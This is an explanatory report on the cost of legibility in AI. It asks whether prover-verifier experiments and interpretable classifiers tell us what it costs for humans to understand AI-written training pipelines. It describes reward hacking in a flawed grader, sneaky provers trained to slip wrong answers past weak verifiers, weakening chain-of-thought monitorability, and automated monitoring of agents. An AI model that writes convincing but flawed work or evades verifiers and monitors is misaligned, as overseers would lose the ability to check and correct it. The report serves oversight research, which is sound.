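# Legible model outputs and legible training code: how far the evidence on cost carries over

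## What can people be asked to read: outputs, models or training code?

A large language model is a program that learns to write text from a large collection of examples. The companies that build these models now use them to write much of the software that trains the next ones. One proposed safeguard, an *understanding requirement*, would allow a company to run an AI-written training pipeline only after human reviewers understand it. The *training pipeline* is the code, data selection, reward definitions and settings that produce a trained model.

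A rule like that would probably add time for review, and it might force a company to give up a method that works well but that nobody can explain. The *legibility tax* is the performance lost by requiring legibility, compared with the same system built without that requirement. People who want a number for it often point to two bodies of measurements. In one, researchers trained language models to write answers that a reader can check. In the other, researchers built classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories, such as loans that will and won't default) simple enough for a person to follow. Neither group set out to measure the legibility tax on training code, so whether their numbers carry over depends on how similar reading training code is to reading an answer or a model.

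### One training run, three things to read

In a small invented example, a laboratory has a language model already trained on a large body of text and wants to improve its arithmetic through post-training, which is further training on a narrower task. A data filter first removes problems the laboratory doesn't want. A script draws one of the remaining problems, say "A box holds 12 pencils. How many pencils are in 17 boxes?", and the model writes eight solutions. A reward function, which is a short piece of code that scores solutions, gives a 1 to each solution that contains the number in the answer key and a 0 to the rest. The script adjusts the model so that solutions scoring above the average of the eight become more likely, then moves on to the next problem.

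The model's outputs are its written solutions, such as "17 × 12 = 17 × 10 + 17 × 2 = 170 + 34 = 204". The person who asked the question, a teacher, or a weaker model that the laboratory uses as a marker reads each one to check whether it is right. Each reading checks only one answer, so the work is repeated for every answer, possibly millions of times a day. A *legible output* is an answer or solution written so that a person or a weaker model can tell whether it is correct.

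A legible solution may not show how the model reached 204. The model may have arrived at the number some other way and produced tidy steps because they earned reward. Finding out how it produces its answers requires examining its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. Interpretability researchers do this reading once per trained model, or at a few points during training. An *interpretable model* is one whose workings a person can follow, such as a short rule list or a small circuit. The arithmetic model would qualify if someone could trace a carrying procedure through its weights.

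The script, the filter and the reward function are the training code. Engineers read it to learn what the procedure will do, ideally before the run and again whenever the code changes. *Readable training code* is pipeline code that a competent reviewer can follow well enough to work out what it does and why. In the arithmetic run, a careful reviewer would notice within a minute that the reward function gives full marks to a "solution" that lists every whole number from 1 to 1,000, because the list contains the right answer to the pencil problem. This flaw could affect every answer the finished model gives, but nobody would find it by marking the solution above, which is correct. A reviewer who follows every line of the script still can't say how the finished model multiplies, because the script only sets how the model learns, and what it learned is in the weights.

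That gap between code and model comes from the way companies now practise machine learning, and one proposal would close it. Segerie and Gédéon suggest having language models write the AI system itself as plain code, through pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues review before accepting them). Reading the code would then mean reading the model. They call their reasoning speculative, but they offer a precedent in the chess program Stockfish, whose code stayed at about 14,000 lines from version 1 to version 10 while its rating rose from 2748 to 3528. They also built a prototype that recognises one class of flower by combining small networks for parts such as petals and leaves, each with under 1,000 parameters. It reached 76% accuracy, while an ordinary network of about that size reached 92%. That 16-point loss comes from making the *model* readable. The arithmetic laboratory could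 have a perfectly readable script without losing any accuracy, because its model would stay as opaque as before.

### Reading, checking and understanding

"Legible" also has several senses, and a text can be legible in one but not another. The weakest sense is that the text is easy to read. For example, "17 × 12 = 17 × 10 + 17 × 2 = 170 + 24 = 194" is wrong, because 17 × 2 is 34, but it is as easy to read as the correct version.

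A stronger demand is that the reader can check the text for errors. A pupil with a calculator can find that 17 × 2 is 34 and reject the answer without knowing why it is legitimate to split 12 into 10 and 2. Someone who knows that the split works because multiplication distributes over addition can also tell that the trick works for any pair of numbers, and which variations on it would fail. Such a reader understands the method, and shows it by being able to predict cases nobody has tried.

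With code the difference matters more. Suppose the AI system that writes the arithmetic pipeline adds one line to the data filter, so that it keeps only the problems that the model currently solves between 20% and 80% of the time. The line is easy to read. A reviewer can check it too, by running it on a hundred problems and confirming that it keeps the right ones. Why would anyone want it, though? The answer lies in how the script learns from the eight attempts. It gives attempt *i* a weight of

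$$A_i = r_i - \bar r,$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward and $\bar r$ is the average over all eight. If six of the eight are right, the average is 0.75, so each correct attempt gets +0.25 and each wrong one gets −0.75, and the model learns from the contrast. If all eight are right, every weight is 1 − 1 = 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight are wrong. Very easy and very hard problems therefore use up computation for almost no benefit, and the filter saves that computation.

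A reviewer who understands this much can also spot a flaw that the hundred-problem check would miss. If the pipeline measures success rates only once, at the start, the filter will keep excluding problems that were once too hard, even after the model has improved enough to learn from them. The run would then be worse than its designers expected, although the code does just what it appears to do.

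Under an understanding requirement, people must have this last kind of grasp of the pipeline. The best-known measurements on language models come from prover–verifier training, in which a stronger model writes solutions and a weaker one judges whether they are correct. These measurements concern the checking of outputs. The classifier studies come closer to measuring understanding, but their readers understand a finished model rather than the pipeline that produced it. So neither body of evidence directly measures the cost of making a pipeline understandable.

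### Why anyone would require understanding

The obvious alternative to reading the training code is to run the pipeline and test the resulting model on a thousand fresh problems. Programmers disagree about how far testing can replace reading code. In the arithmetic example, marking fresh problems with a calculator would give a good estimate of accuracy whatever the training code looked like. But if the test uses the pipeline's own marking rule, a model that lists every number up to 1,000 gets a perfect score.

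*Automation collapse*, an essay from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, turns this worry into a general argument. Its subject is AI systems that carry out safety research, including inventing new training methods, and it compares several ways of organising the work. People can write the overall method themselves and let AI fill in details that they are confident can't spoil it. Or AI can write the method while people judge it only by experiments on the models that come out. Or AI can write the method and people check the method itself, reading the scientific and mathematical explanation of how it works alongside the results. (The essay sets aside the option of simply trusting the AI to know when it is right, which would take more capable systems than such plans usually assume.)

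The essay argues that judging novel methods by experiment alone doesn't free people from having to understand them. When an AI research agent can freely generate data, collect human ratings and launch training jobs, there are two possible reasons to trust a result that passes a set of experiments. People might work out afterwards what the agent did and why the resulting models ought to be safe, which amounts to checking the method. Or they might have good reason to think that the agent, environment and experiments together would catch an unsafe model. In that case, people have designed a safety method themselves, with AI supplying details, and it needs the same written justification as any other human design. The "collapse" is that both reasons depend on people evaluating a method. Limiting how hard the agent can optimise against the tests doesn't avoid this, because someone still has to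 understand why the limit is tight enough.

This leaves plenty of room for experiments, but it rules out confidence that rests on experiments alone. How much that matters depends on the case. As one reader pointed out in reply to the essay, the argument that links a test result to a conclusion can sometimes be trivial, and for accuracy at arithmetic it nearly is. It is no longer trivial when the concern is rare behaviour across a huge range of possible inputs, or a model that acts differently under test.

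A harder objection applies to the understanding requirement itself. Having people check an AI's explanations helps only if they accept good ones and reject bad ones, and the explanations may be unlike anything the reviewers have learned to judge. Another reader asked why the human-checked route doesn't collapse by the same reasoning. *Automation collapse* does not fully answer this. It accepts that checking may be hard and recommends that people decide in advance what the standards of evidence are and who will do the overseeing. One of the known problems it lists applies directly to code review. A person may judge every step of a long sequence safe and still not know whether the whole sequence is safe. The value of an understanding requirement therefore depends largely on how well reviewers can notice when they have not understood.

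Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised a version of this concern in an amended filing for its stock-market listing. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company does not foresee being able to use Claude safely to design and build successive frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding. Oversight and understanding are separate, since a laboratory could supervise a process closely without understanding it. Anthropic also worries that its models may improve faster than its means of measuring them, because the data it relies on arrive late and might reveal an acceleration only after the fact. Reading a training pipeline before the run is one of the few checks that this delay doesn't affect.

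### Who writes training code now

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to the filing reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The company also says that Claude runs experiments, generates and processes training data, automates evaluations and safety audits, and reviews code. In the arithmetic run, that would cover the script, the filter, the test and part of the review.

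The 90% figure is hard to interpret. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, a change or a batch of changes, and doesn't disclose how much generated code goes into use without human edits. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) reports two figures the company gave earlier in the year, over 80% for production code and, by the leadership's estimate, over 90% when scripts and experimental code are included. Much training code starts as scripts and experiments, so the higher figure may be more relevant here, but neither figure covers training code alone.

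For a requirement that people understand the code, the volume may matter more than the share. Business Standard reports that the average amount of code each engineer contributed per day between July and September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. An engineer who could read a day's contribution in half an hour in 2024 would need over 22 hours at the same pace. Some of the extra code is surely routine, and nobody proposes that every engineer read all of it. But no plausible gain in reading speed would make up for an increase that large, so any such rule would have to specify which code it covers.

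Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports. On the scale Anthropic used, which comes from the research group Epoch AI, "led" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at that level or the one below, where AI does large portions under close human direction, and none of it was fully autonomous. In places, people already do little of the supervision. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action they took, and a second automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. Such monitoring can catch an agent doing something it shouldn't,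 but it isn't meant to establish what a training pipeline will do.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some components have been automated with humans still involved. This finding and Anthropic's 90% figure could both be true of the same laboratory, because Anthropic's figure is about who wrote the code and Google's finding is about whether people still take part in the research.

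OpenAI's figures come closest to the training run itself. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and 35% of tasks that involve launching them. Between March and October, their success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, so people still step into most of these longer tasks. But a person can fix a failed launch or steer a change with only a rough idea of why the code works, and none of these figures gives the share of AI-written training code that a person understood before it ran.

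### Three kinds of cost

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, describes three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. An alignment tax is any additional cost of making an AI system behave as people intend. A *performance tax* is a drop in capability compared with the unaligned model. A *development tax* is the extra effort and expense, such as researchers' time, computation and pay for human feedback. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the extra calendar time before a sufficiently aligned model is ready.

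Leike also suggests converting the performance tax into money by asking how much more computation the aligned model needs, when it is in use, to get back to Z. Suppose the arithmetic laboratory's unrestricted pipeline yields a model that solves 90% of test problems, and the version its reviewers can understand yields one that solves 88%. If the weaker model gets back to 90% by writing two solutions to each problem and submitting the better one, it uses twice the computation, so the tax is 100%. The *compute multiple*, which is how many times as much computation a constrained method needs to match an unconstrained one, is then 2. The tax can also be negative. Leike notes that alignment training has sometimes raised benchmark scores, and a reviewer who repairs the faulty reward function in the arithmetic run would probably raise them too.

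How large a performance tax is tolerable depends on what the AI system is used for. Where companies compete for customers, Leike thinks that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. For systems that do alignment research, a much larger tax could be tolerable. If that research would cost 1% of the budget for a new model, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%. A requirement that people understand training pipelines would fall awkwardly between these cases, since the pipeline produces the model that a company sells. Leike adds that the tax must not be much higher for the next generation of models than for the current one, or the losses will compound. This condition matters for training pipelines too, because a slightly weaker model would also be slightly worse at writing the next pipeline.

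Most legibility studies report only the performance tax, which is the difference in a system's accuracy with and without a legibility constraint. This is a reasonable measure for outputs, because once a model has learned to write checkable answers, the loss of accuracy recurs with every answer. An understanding requirement could instead cause little or no loss of accuracy but add expense and delay before training begins. If reviewers spend three weeks on the arithmetic pipeline and then approve it unchanged, the model solves 90% of its problems with or without the review, so the performance tax is zero, but the laboratory has paid for three weeks of expert time and started its run three weeks late.

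## What did prover-verifier training show about the cost of checkable answers?

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained the same language model at OpenAI in two ways. One version earned reward for right answers alone, and the other for right answers that a much weaker model could check. The second version's accuracy on grade-school maths problems was about 20 percentage points lower, and this gap is the best-known figure for the legibility tax. Later work suggests that the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers set up the training.

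### Training for the answer alone

The first version worked much like the pencil-counting run described earlier. The model came from the GPT-4 family and had already learned from some human-written derivations, so its solutions were readable at first. They grew longer as it worked each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, although they still ended in the right number.

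The reward did not penalize this. A grader that checks only the final number gives the same score to a clean derivation and a page of repetition, so training reinforces any habit that makes the right number more likely, whether or not people can follow the solution.

To measure the effect on readers, the researchers showed 75 contractors a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. The contractors had 45 seconds to judge each one, without a calculator or scratch paper. They could reliably tell right from wrong when the solutions came from the starting model, but they were slower and less accurate with solutions from the correctness-only model. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a short summary for general readers, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could solve only some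 of the time, which is where a check is most useful.

### Two conditions for a checkable answer

The second version used a game from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which adapted it from the theory of interactive proofs. The stronger model, the prover, may argue for a wrong answer, so its messages are useful only as far as the weaker model, the verifier, can check them.

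Kirchner and colleagues define a checkable prover by two conditions. Let $x$ be a problem and $\pi(x)$ the prover's solution. Let $\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}$ equal 1 if the solution's final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier's verdict $v$ runs from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), and $\mathcal{H}$ is the family of models of the same kind as the prover. The first condition is *completeness*:

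$$\forall x:\quad \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,\pi(x)) = v(x,\pi(x)) = 1.$$

The second is *soundness*:

$$\forall \pi' \in \mathcal{H},\ \forall x:\quad \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,\pi'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0.$$

For the problem of 17 boxes with 12 pencils each, completeness requires the prover to reach 204 and the verifier to accept its solution. Soundness requires that no model of the prover's kind can write a solution ending in the wrong answer 194 that the verifier accepts. Either condition is easy to meet alone, because a verifier can accept every correct solution by accepting everything, or be perfectly sound by rejecting everything.

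"Correct" in these formulas refers only to the final answer, so a solution with nonsense in the middle counts as correct if its final answer is 204. The contractors had a stricter task because they were told to judge the whole solution. Completeness also combines two separable requirements, that the prover be right and that the verifier be able to tell, and this matters for the tax.

The order of play also matters. Anil and colleagues proved that the game has bad solutions if the prover commits to a strategy first. For example, if a fixed prover's wrong answers all happened to open with the same phrase, the verifier could score perfectly by rejecting answers that open with it, without learning any arithmetic. A verifier that has to commit first needs a rule that works whatever the prover does next. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, verifiers trained alongside fully cooperative provers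 were easy to deceive.

Kirchner and colleagues proved that completeness and soundness hold exactly when the game reaches a *Stackelberg equilibrium* in which the verifier moves first and its move is optimal given that the prover will make its best reply. Their proof assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Language models are more limited, and training may not reach the equilibrium, so they aimed only to approximate it in their experiment.

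### Rounds and rewards

A single language model played two provers, and the prompt told it which one to be. As the *helpful* prover it had to write a correct, convincing solution. As the *sneaky* prover it had to write a convincing solution with a subtle flaw that changed the answer. Each round of training then had two phases:

1. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the verifier on solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong. The verifier learned to score right solutions above wrong ones for the same problem.
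2. They trained a fresh copy of the prover in both roles, using the new verifier's scores as part of the reward. The resulting solutions joined the verifier's training data for the next round.

Only the data carried over between rounds. A trick that had worked on one verifier became a training example for the next, so the sneaky prover needed a new one. OpenAI's summary includes a problem that asks for the age of Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna. She is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the right answer is 45. In the first round the sneaky prover calculated 5 × 9 as 36, which is easy to notice. By the third round it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and made no further errors in reaching 75, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the flaw.

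The reward in the second phase is where accuracy and checkability come into conflict. For each problem and role, the prover wrote a batch of solutions. The researchers subtracted the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score to get a centred score $V'$. The reward for a solution $z$ was then

$$R(z) = \begin{cases} c \cdot h \cdot V'(z) & \text{if } V'(z) > 0,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

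where $c$ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $h$ is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role.

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to the pencil problem and the verifier scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5, so the centred scores are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If the first solution reaches the correct answer, 204, it gets a reward of 1.5. If the second ends in 194, it gets −0.5. The last two get −1 each, even if they also reach 204. A correct solution that the verifier scores poorly therefore gets a lower reward than a wrong one that it scores fairly well. This rule may explain some of the lost accuracy, since it can push the model away from methods that work but that the verifier can't check.

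The researchers chose this rule because the obvious alternative trained badly. The alternative rewarded a prover with the verifier's score only when the solution fitted the prover's role, and gave a low fixed reward otherwise, so a right answer from the helpful prover always received more than a wrong one. Under that rule, the two provers quickly settled into distinct styles. The verifier could then separate right from wrong largely by recognising which prover had written the text, the same failure as with the telltale phrase. Under the rule the researchers kept, a very small classifier could identify the prover almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last. They did not test the alternative with people, so it is unknown whether a reward that favours accuracy more could have produced equally readable solutions with better tuning.

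### The 20-point gap

Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems and its solutions became easier to judge. By the end, it was much more accurate than the starting model, and contractors could judge its solutions about as well as they could judge the starting model's. It was still less accurate than the version trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the checkable prover and 80% for the correctness-only one.

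How large this loss of accuracy looks depends on the comparison. The prover trained for checkable answers solved 60% of the problems, against 80% for the model trained for correctness alone, so it gave a quarter fewer right answers and twice as many wrong ones. OpenAI describes the same result more favourably, reporting that the method kept half of the improvement from training for correctness alone. If both descriptions are accurate, the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

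None of these figures is a compute multiple. One way to measure one would be to have the checkable prover write several solutions to each problem, have the verifier pick the best, and count how many solutions it takes to reach 80% accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues had the verifier pick the best of many solutions, but to test the verifier, they made half of the solutions in each set correct. That removes the differences in accuracy that extra compute would have to make up.

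### Who the answer has to be legible to

The 20-point gap also comes from a main experiment with a particular verifier, whose initial training used about a thousandth as much compute as the prover's. The dynamics stayed much the same for verifiers with up to about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. Outside that range, the method failed in two different ways.

When the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote badly. Asked for the age of Shawna's father, one prover repeatedly wrote that it would define some useful concepts, then concluded that he had paid 385 dollars instead of giving an age. The researchers suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work, which leaves the prover with no meaningful objective.

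A verifier as large as the prover led to strong performance but poor legibility. The verifier also failed to become harder to fool from one round to the next. The researchers suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it, but they caution that poorly chosen training settings could explain both failures.

Within the working range, larger verifiers were harder to exploit. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack them, using three rewards. After the initial round, none of these provers learned to fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. So even within one experiment, the trade-off for checkable answers depends on the verifier's strength. A strong verifier may put little pressure on the prover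 to write clearly, leaving people unable to follow the solutions, while a very weak one can ruin the solutions altogether.

Solutions written for a small language model also suited people, which is somewhat surprising. The contractors took no part in the training, so their improvement is the best evidence that the method made solutions more readable in general. However, they were checking school arithmetic, which they already knew how to do.

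### Reasons to distrust the number

The researchers think their estimate may be too high. A language model usually gets more problems right when it can write out its working before it answers. In this experiment the working was also the final explanation, so the model couldn't try a messy approach, abandon it and then present a clean version. Requiring clean text therefore also limited how it could reason. They suggested letting one model solve the problem without this limit and training a second to turn its working into something checkable.

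Some of the accuracy loss may also have had little to do with legibility. The helpful prover's accuracy dipped at the end of each round, when the sneaky prover was getting most of its answers wrong on purpose. The researchers suggest this may be because the two provers shared one set of weights. They also say they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model's answers were less accurate but easier to read. Comparing against that stage would have shown a smaller accuracy gap, but they knew of no principled way to choose it.

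Other features of the setup made the task easier than most, so the loss of accuracy could be larger elsewhere. The researchers used a single dataset of fairly easy problems with standard solutions. Every problem had a known answer, which both the verifier's training and the prover's reward required. The starting model had already been trained on human derivations, including some from the same dataset. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* illustrates the danger of illegible AI work with a compact piece of sorting code, but all its measurements come from school maths.

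Some of the human evidence is also weaker because it comes from a pilot, run before the main study, with ten people and a one-minute limit. They judged solutions from the earliest round first and worked through the later ones over a month, so practice or fatigue could explain changes between rounds. The claim that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch depends on this pilot, as does the human data for the equal-sized verifier. The helpful prover's results come from the main study, which assigned solutions at random to 75 contractors.

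### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee built the two-model arrangement. They trained a *solver* for correctness alone, then froze it. A second model, the *translator*, received the problem and the solver's working and rewrote the working for a reader. The translator had to keep the solver's final answer, which Kim and Lee call *faithfulness*.

This required a change to the definitions. In place of the original completeness condition, they used

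$$\forall x:\quad \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,\pi(x)) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,\pi(x)) = 1.$$

The verifier must now accept every correct solution, but the prover doesn't have to be correct every time. A system that solves only 57% of problems can satisfy this condition, whereas the original condition would count each of its mistakes as a failure of checkability. Kim and Lee proved that the equilibria of their revised game are the ones in which the translator is faithful and its solutions are checkable.

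The training again ran in rounds, with a sneaky translator that was trained to get wrong answers past the verifier. When the solver was wrong, the faithful translator still had to report the wrong answer, but it lost reward if the verifier rated the result highly convincing. This incentive is sensible because a translator that made the solver's errors more persuasive would be worse than no translator.

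Kim and Lee used much smaller models than OpenAI had. The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, which solved 9.6% of the test problems before training. The trained solver got 57.0% right, and 56.9% were right after translation, a difference of about one problem in a test set of 1,024. The same starting model solved only 22.3% when they trained it with their own version of the original method.

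| Design | Accuracy without legibility training | Accuracy with it | Tax in points | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues, one model | about 80% | about 60% | about 20 | about 25% |
| Kim and Lee's version of that method | 57.0% | 22.3% | 34.7 | 61% |
| Kim and Lee, separate translator | 57.0% | 56.9% | 0.1 | 0.2% |

The last two rows share a starting model and a source of maths problems, yet the tax falls from 34.7 points to almost nothing. The first two rows use roughly the same method, but their taxes still differ by nearly 15 points. When Kim and Lee reproduced the original, they scaled the verifier's scores differently, gave the sneaky prover the right answer, and used a different training algorithm and different prompts. Their verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, which is proportionally far larger than the verifiers that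 had worked for OpenAI, although parameters and training compute are different measures. They also stopped the baseline after four rounds, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. The 22.3% therefore shows how badly the one-model method can go, but it is a poor estimate of the minimum tax for that method.

The near-zero tax needs as much caution, because Kim and Lee's prompt gave the translator the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer. It did so 99.8% of the time. A model that copies answers this reliably will match the solver's accuracy whatever happens to the explanation, so the 56.9% is little evidence about the legibility tax. Any tax would show up in how well people can check the translations, but Kim and Lee ran no human test.

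One of the paper's samples shows that a shorter, tidier solution can leave out the step a checker needs. A librarian lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the solver must find the total. The trained solver worked out 3 × 42 = 126, added 42 and 126, and answered 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator stated the 42 and the 126, then wrote 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator from the same round wrote almost the same two steps and answered 126. A reader can't tell from the steps alone which answer is right and has to go back to the question. In this case, the solver's original text was easier to check than the translation. We can't tell from one sample how common this is.

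Kim and Lee offer another explanation for the tax in the one-model design. Their baseline prover, like OpenAI's, had no private space to reason before writing its proof. If that was the main problem, a single model with a scratchpad might do nearly as well as a solver and a translator. They list this experiment as future work. It would help show how much of the loss came from requiring checkable text and how much from making the model reason in that text.

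Even if accuracy survives, using a translator takes more computation. The system writes two texts for every problem, so if they are about equally long, it generates twice as much text. Under Leike's method of converting a performance loss into computation, that alone could amount to a tax of around 100% on each answer, and training the translator takes further computation. This may be worthwhile for school maths. The translation works there because a reader who wants to know whether 168 is right can check it and ignore how the solver found the number. But if a training script were translated into a readable version, the computer would still run the original.

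### Written reasoning in newer models

A weaker tension between accuracy and legibility also appears in models that weren't trained to be legible. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 open models on maths, science and law-school logic questions. They gave two small models progressively longer openings of each piece and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to produce reasoning that helped the small models less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate of the 12, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for helpfulness.

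There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the four most accurate models and had the most helpful reasoning of all. The 12 models also differ in size, maker and training, so the correlation can't show how much accuracy any one of them would lose if its developers trained it to be more legible. But the correlation does make it less likely that the trade-off is unique to OpenAI's experiment.

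Written reasoning has since become a less dependable guide to how models reach their answers. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models which are better at predicting text can reason better without writing the steps down, and that later training can increase their control over what their written reasoning contains. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

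## What does it cost to make a model itself interpretable?

If a language model's written reasoning is a poor guide to how it reaches its answers, another option is to build a model whose workings people can read directly. Researchers have long tried this on tabular data, which fit in a spreadsheet with one row per case and one column per fact, such as a lender's records of income, age and missed payments. Interpretable models often lose no measurable accuracy on such data. But a leading attempt with language models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of similar ability.

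### Is the trade-off a myth?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a deep neural network or a large collection of decision trees often does no better than a short list of if-then rules or logistic regression, which gives each fact a weight and adds them up. This applies when the data is structured and well prepared, and each column means something by itself. For such data, Rudin calls the common assumption that a model simple enough to read must be less accurate than a complicated one a myth.

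One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in parole and bail decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest equally well. The long questionnaire also leaves more room for data-entry mistakes. If 1% of entries are wrong and the errors are independent, then $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%, of the forms contain at least one mistake.

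Rudin's other main example is a project that used messy records dating back to the 1890s to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data. The team gained much more by reading its models to find faults in the data, then correcting those faults and retraining. If that is right, the legibility tax in this project was negative. But the project had no control group, and a team with an opaque model might have found some of the same faults.

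In a later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) still see no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But they narrow the disagreement by conceding that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be *sparse*, meaning that it uses few facts or rules, and especially when it has to be extremely small. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how simple the model has to be.

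A formal definition helps here. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the models that a lender would consider, and let $\mathcal{H}_I$ be the ones that its reviewers can read. Write $R(h)$ for the share of new cases that model $h$ gets wrong. The cost of interpretability is then

$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}_I} R(h) \;-\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h),$$

the lowest error within the readable class minus the lowest error overall. This can't be negative, because every readable model is also one of the models in $\mathcal{H}$. The electrical grid doesn't contradict this. The formula compares the best possible models on fixed data, while Rudin's team compared the models it actually built on data that it kept improving.

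### Why a simple model may be good enough

When Rudin and others explain why the cost is so often small, they point to the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model whose error is within a small margin $\theta$ of the best:

$$\{\,h \in \mathcal{H} : R(h) \le \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} R(h') + \theta\,\}.$$

The Rashomon set is named after a Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The statistician Leo Breiman used the name for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well. The cost of interpretability is at most $\theta$ exactly when the Rashomon set contains a readable model. According to Rudin and colleagues, Lesia Semenova and co-workers showed that a large Rashomon set is more likely to contain one.

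Noise in the data can make the set large. For example, suppose a lender knows three yes-or-no facts about each applicant: whether they have a steady job, own a home and have ever missed a payment. That gives eight kinds of applicant, which we assume are equally common. A model predicts "repays" or "defaults" for each kind, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible models. We call a model readable if it depends on at most one fact. Eight models qualify: two that give everyone the same prediction, and two for each of the three facts.

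Each kind of applicant has a usual outcome, but a share $\rho$ of applicants go against it. The best model predicts the usual outcome for every kind, and its error is $\rho$. A model that gets the usual outcome wrong for $k$ of the eight kinds has error

$$R = \rho + (1 - 2\rho)\,\frac{k}{8},$$

because on a misjudged kind it is wrong $1-\rho$ of the time instead of $\rho$. The more noise there is, the less each misjudged kind costs. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the numbers are as follows.

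| Applicants who go against their kind | Extra error per misjudged kind | Models in the Rashomon set | Patterns of usual outcomes for which the set includes a one-fact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 points | 1 of 256 | 8 of 256 (3%) |
| 30% | 5 points | 9 of 256 | 72 of 256 (28%) |
| 40% | 2.5 points | 37 of 256 | 184 of 256 (72%) |

As the noise rises, the complicated rules lose most of their advantage, though the simple rules get no better. At 40% noise, even the best model is wrong about two applicants in five. If an interpretable model loses little accuracy, that can therefore be a sign that the data contain little for any model to learn.

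The argument requires a large Rashomon set, which may not exist when the answer follows exactly from the inputs, as it does in arithmetic. It also requires a margin that the user can accept, and a lender might well object to losing 5 points. Finally, readable models have to be spread among the good ones. Suppose applicants usually default when they have exactly one of a steady job and a home, and usually repay when they have both or neither. Every one-fact rule misjudges four of the eight kinds of applicant, and even at 40% noise it is 10 points worse than the best model. If someone adds a column that records "exactly one of the two", a one-fact rule becomes as good as any model. This is why so much of Rudin's case depends on meaningful features and careful preparation. The argument is also about classifiers, and whether it holds for training recipes is a separate question.

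### More data can raise the cost

A model's error depends on both the lowest possible error in its class and how well the learning algorithm can find a good model from a limited sample. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, use this to explain why some studies find a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy and others don't. They leave interpretability undefined, assuming only that someone can judge each model readable or not without looking at the training sample, and examine what happens when the algorithm must choose from the readable ones.

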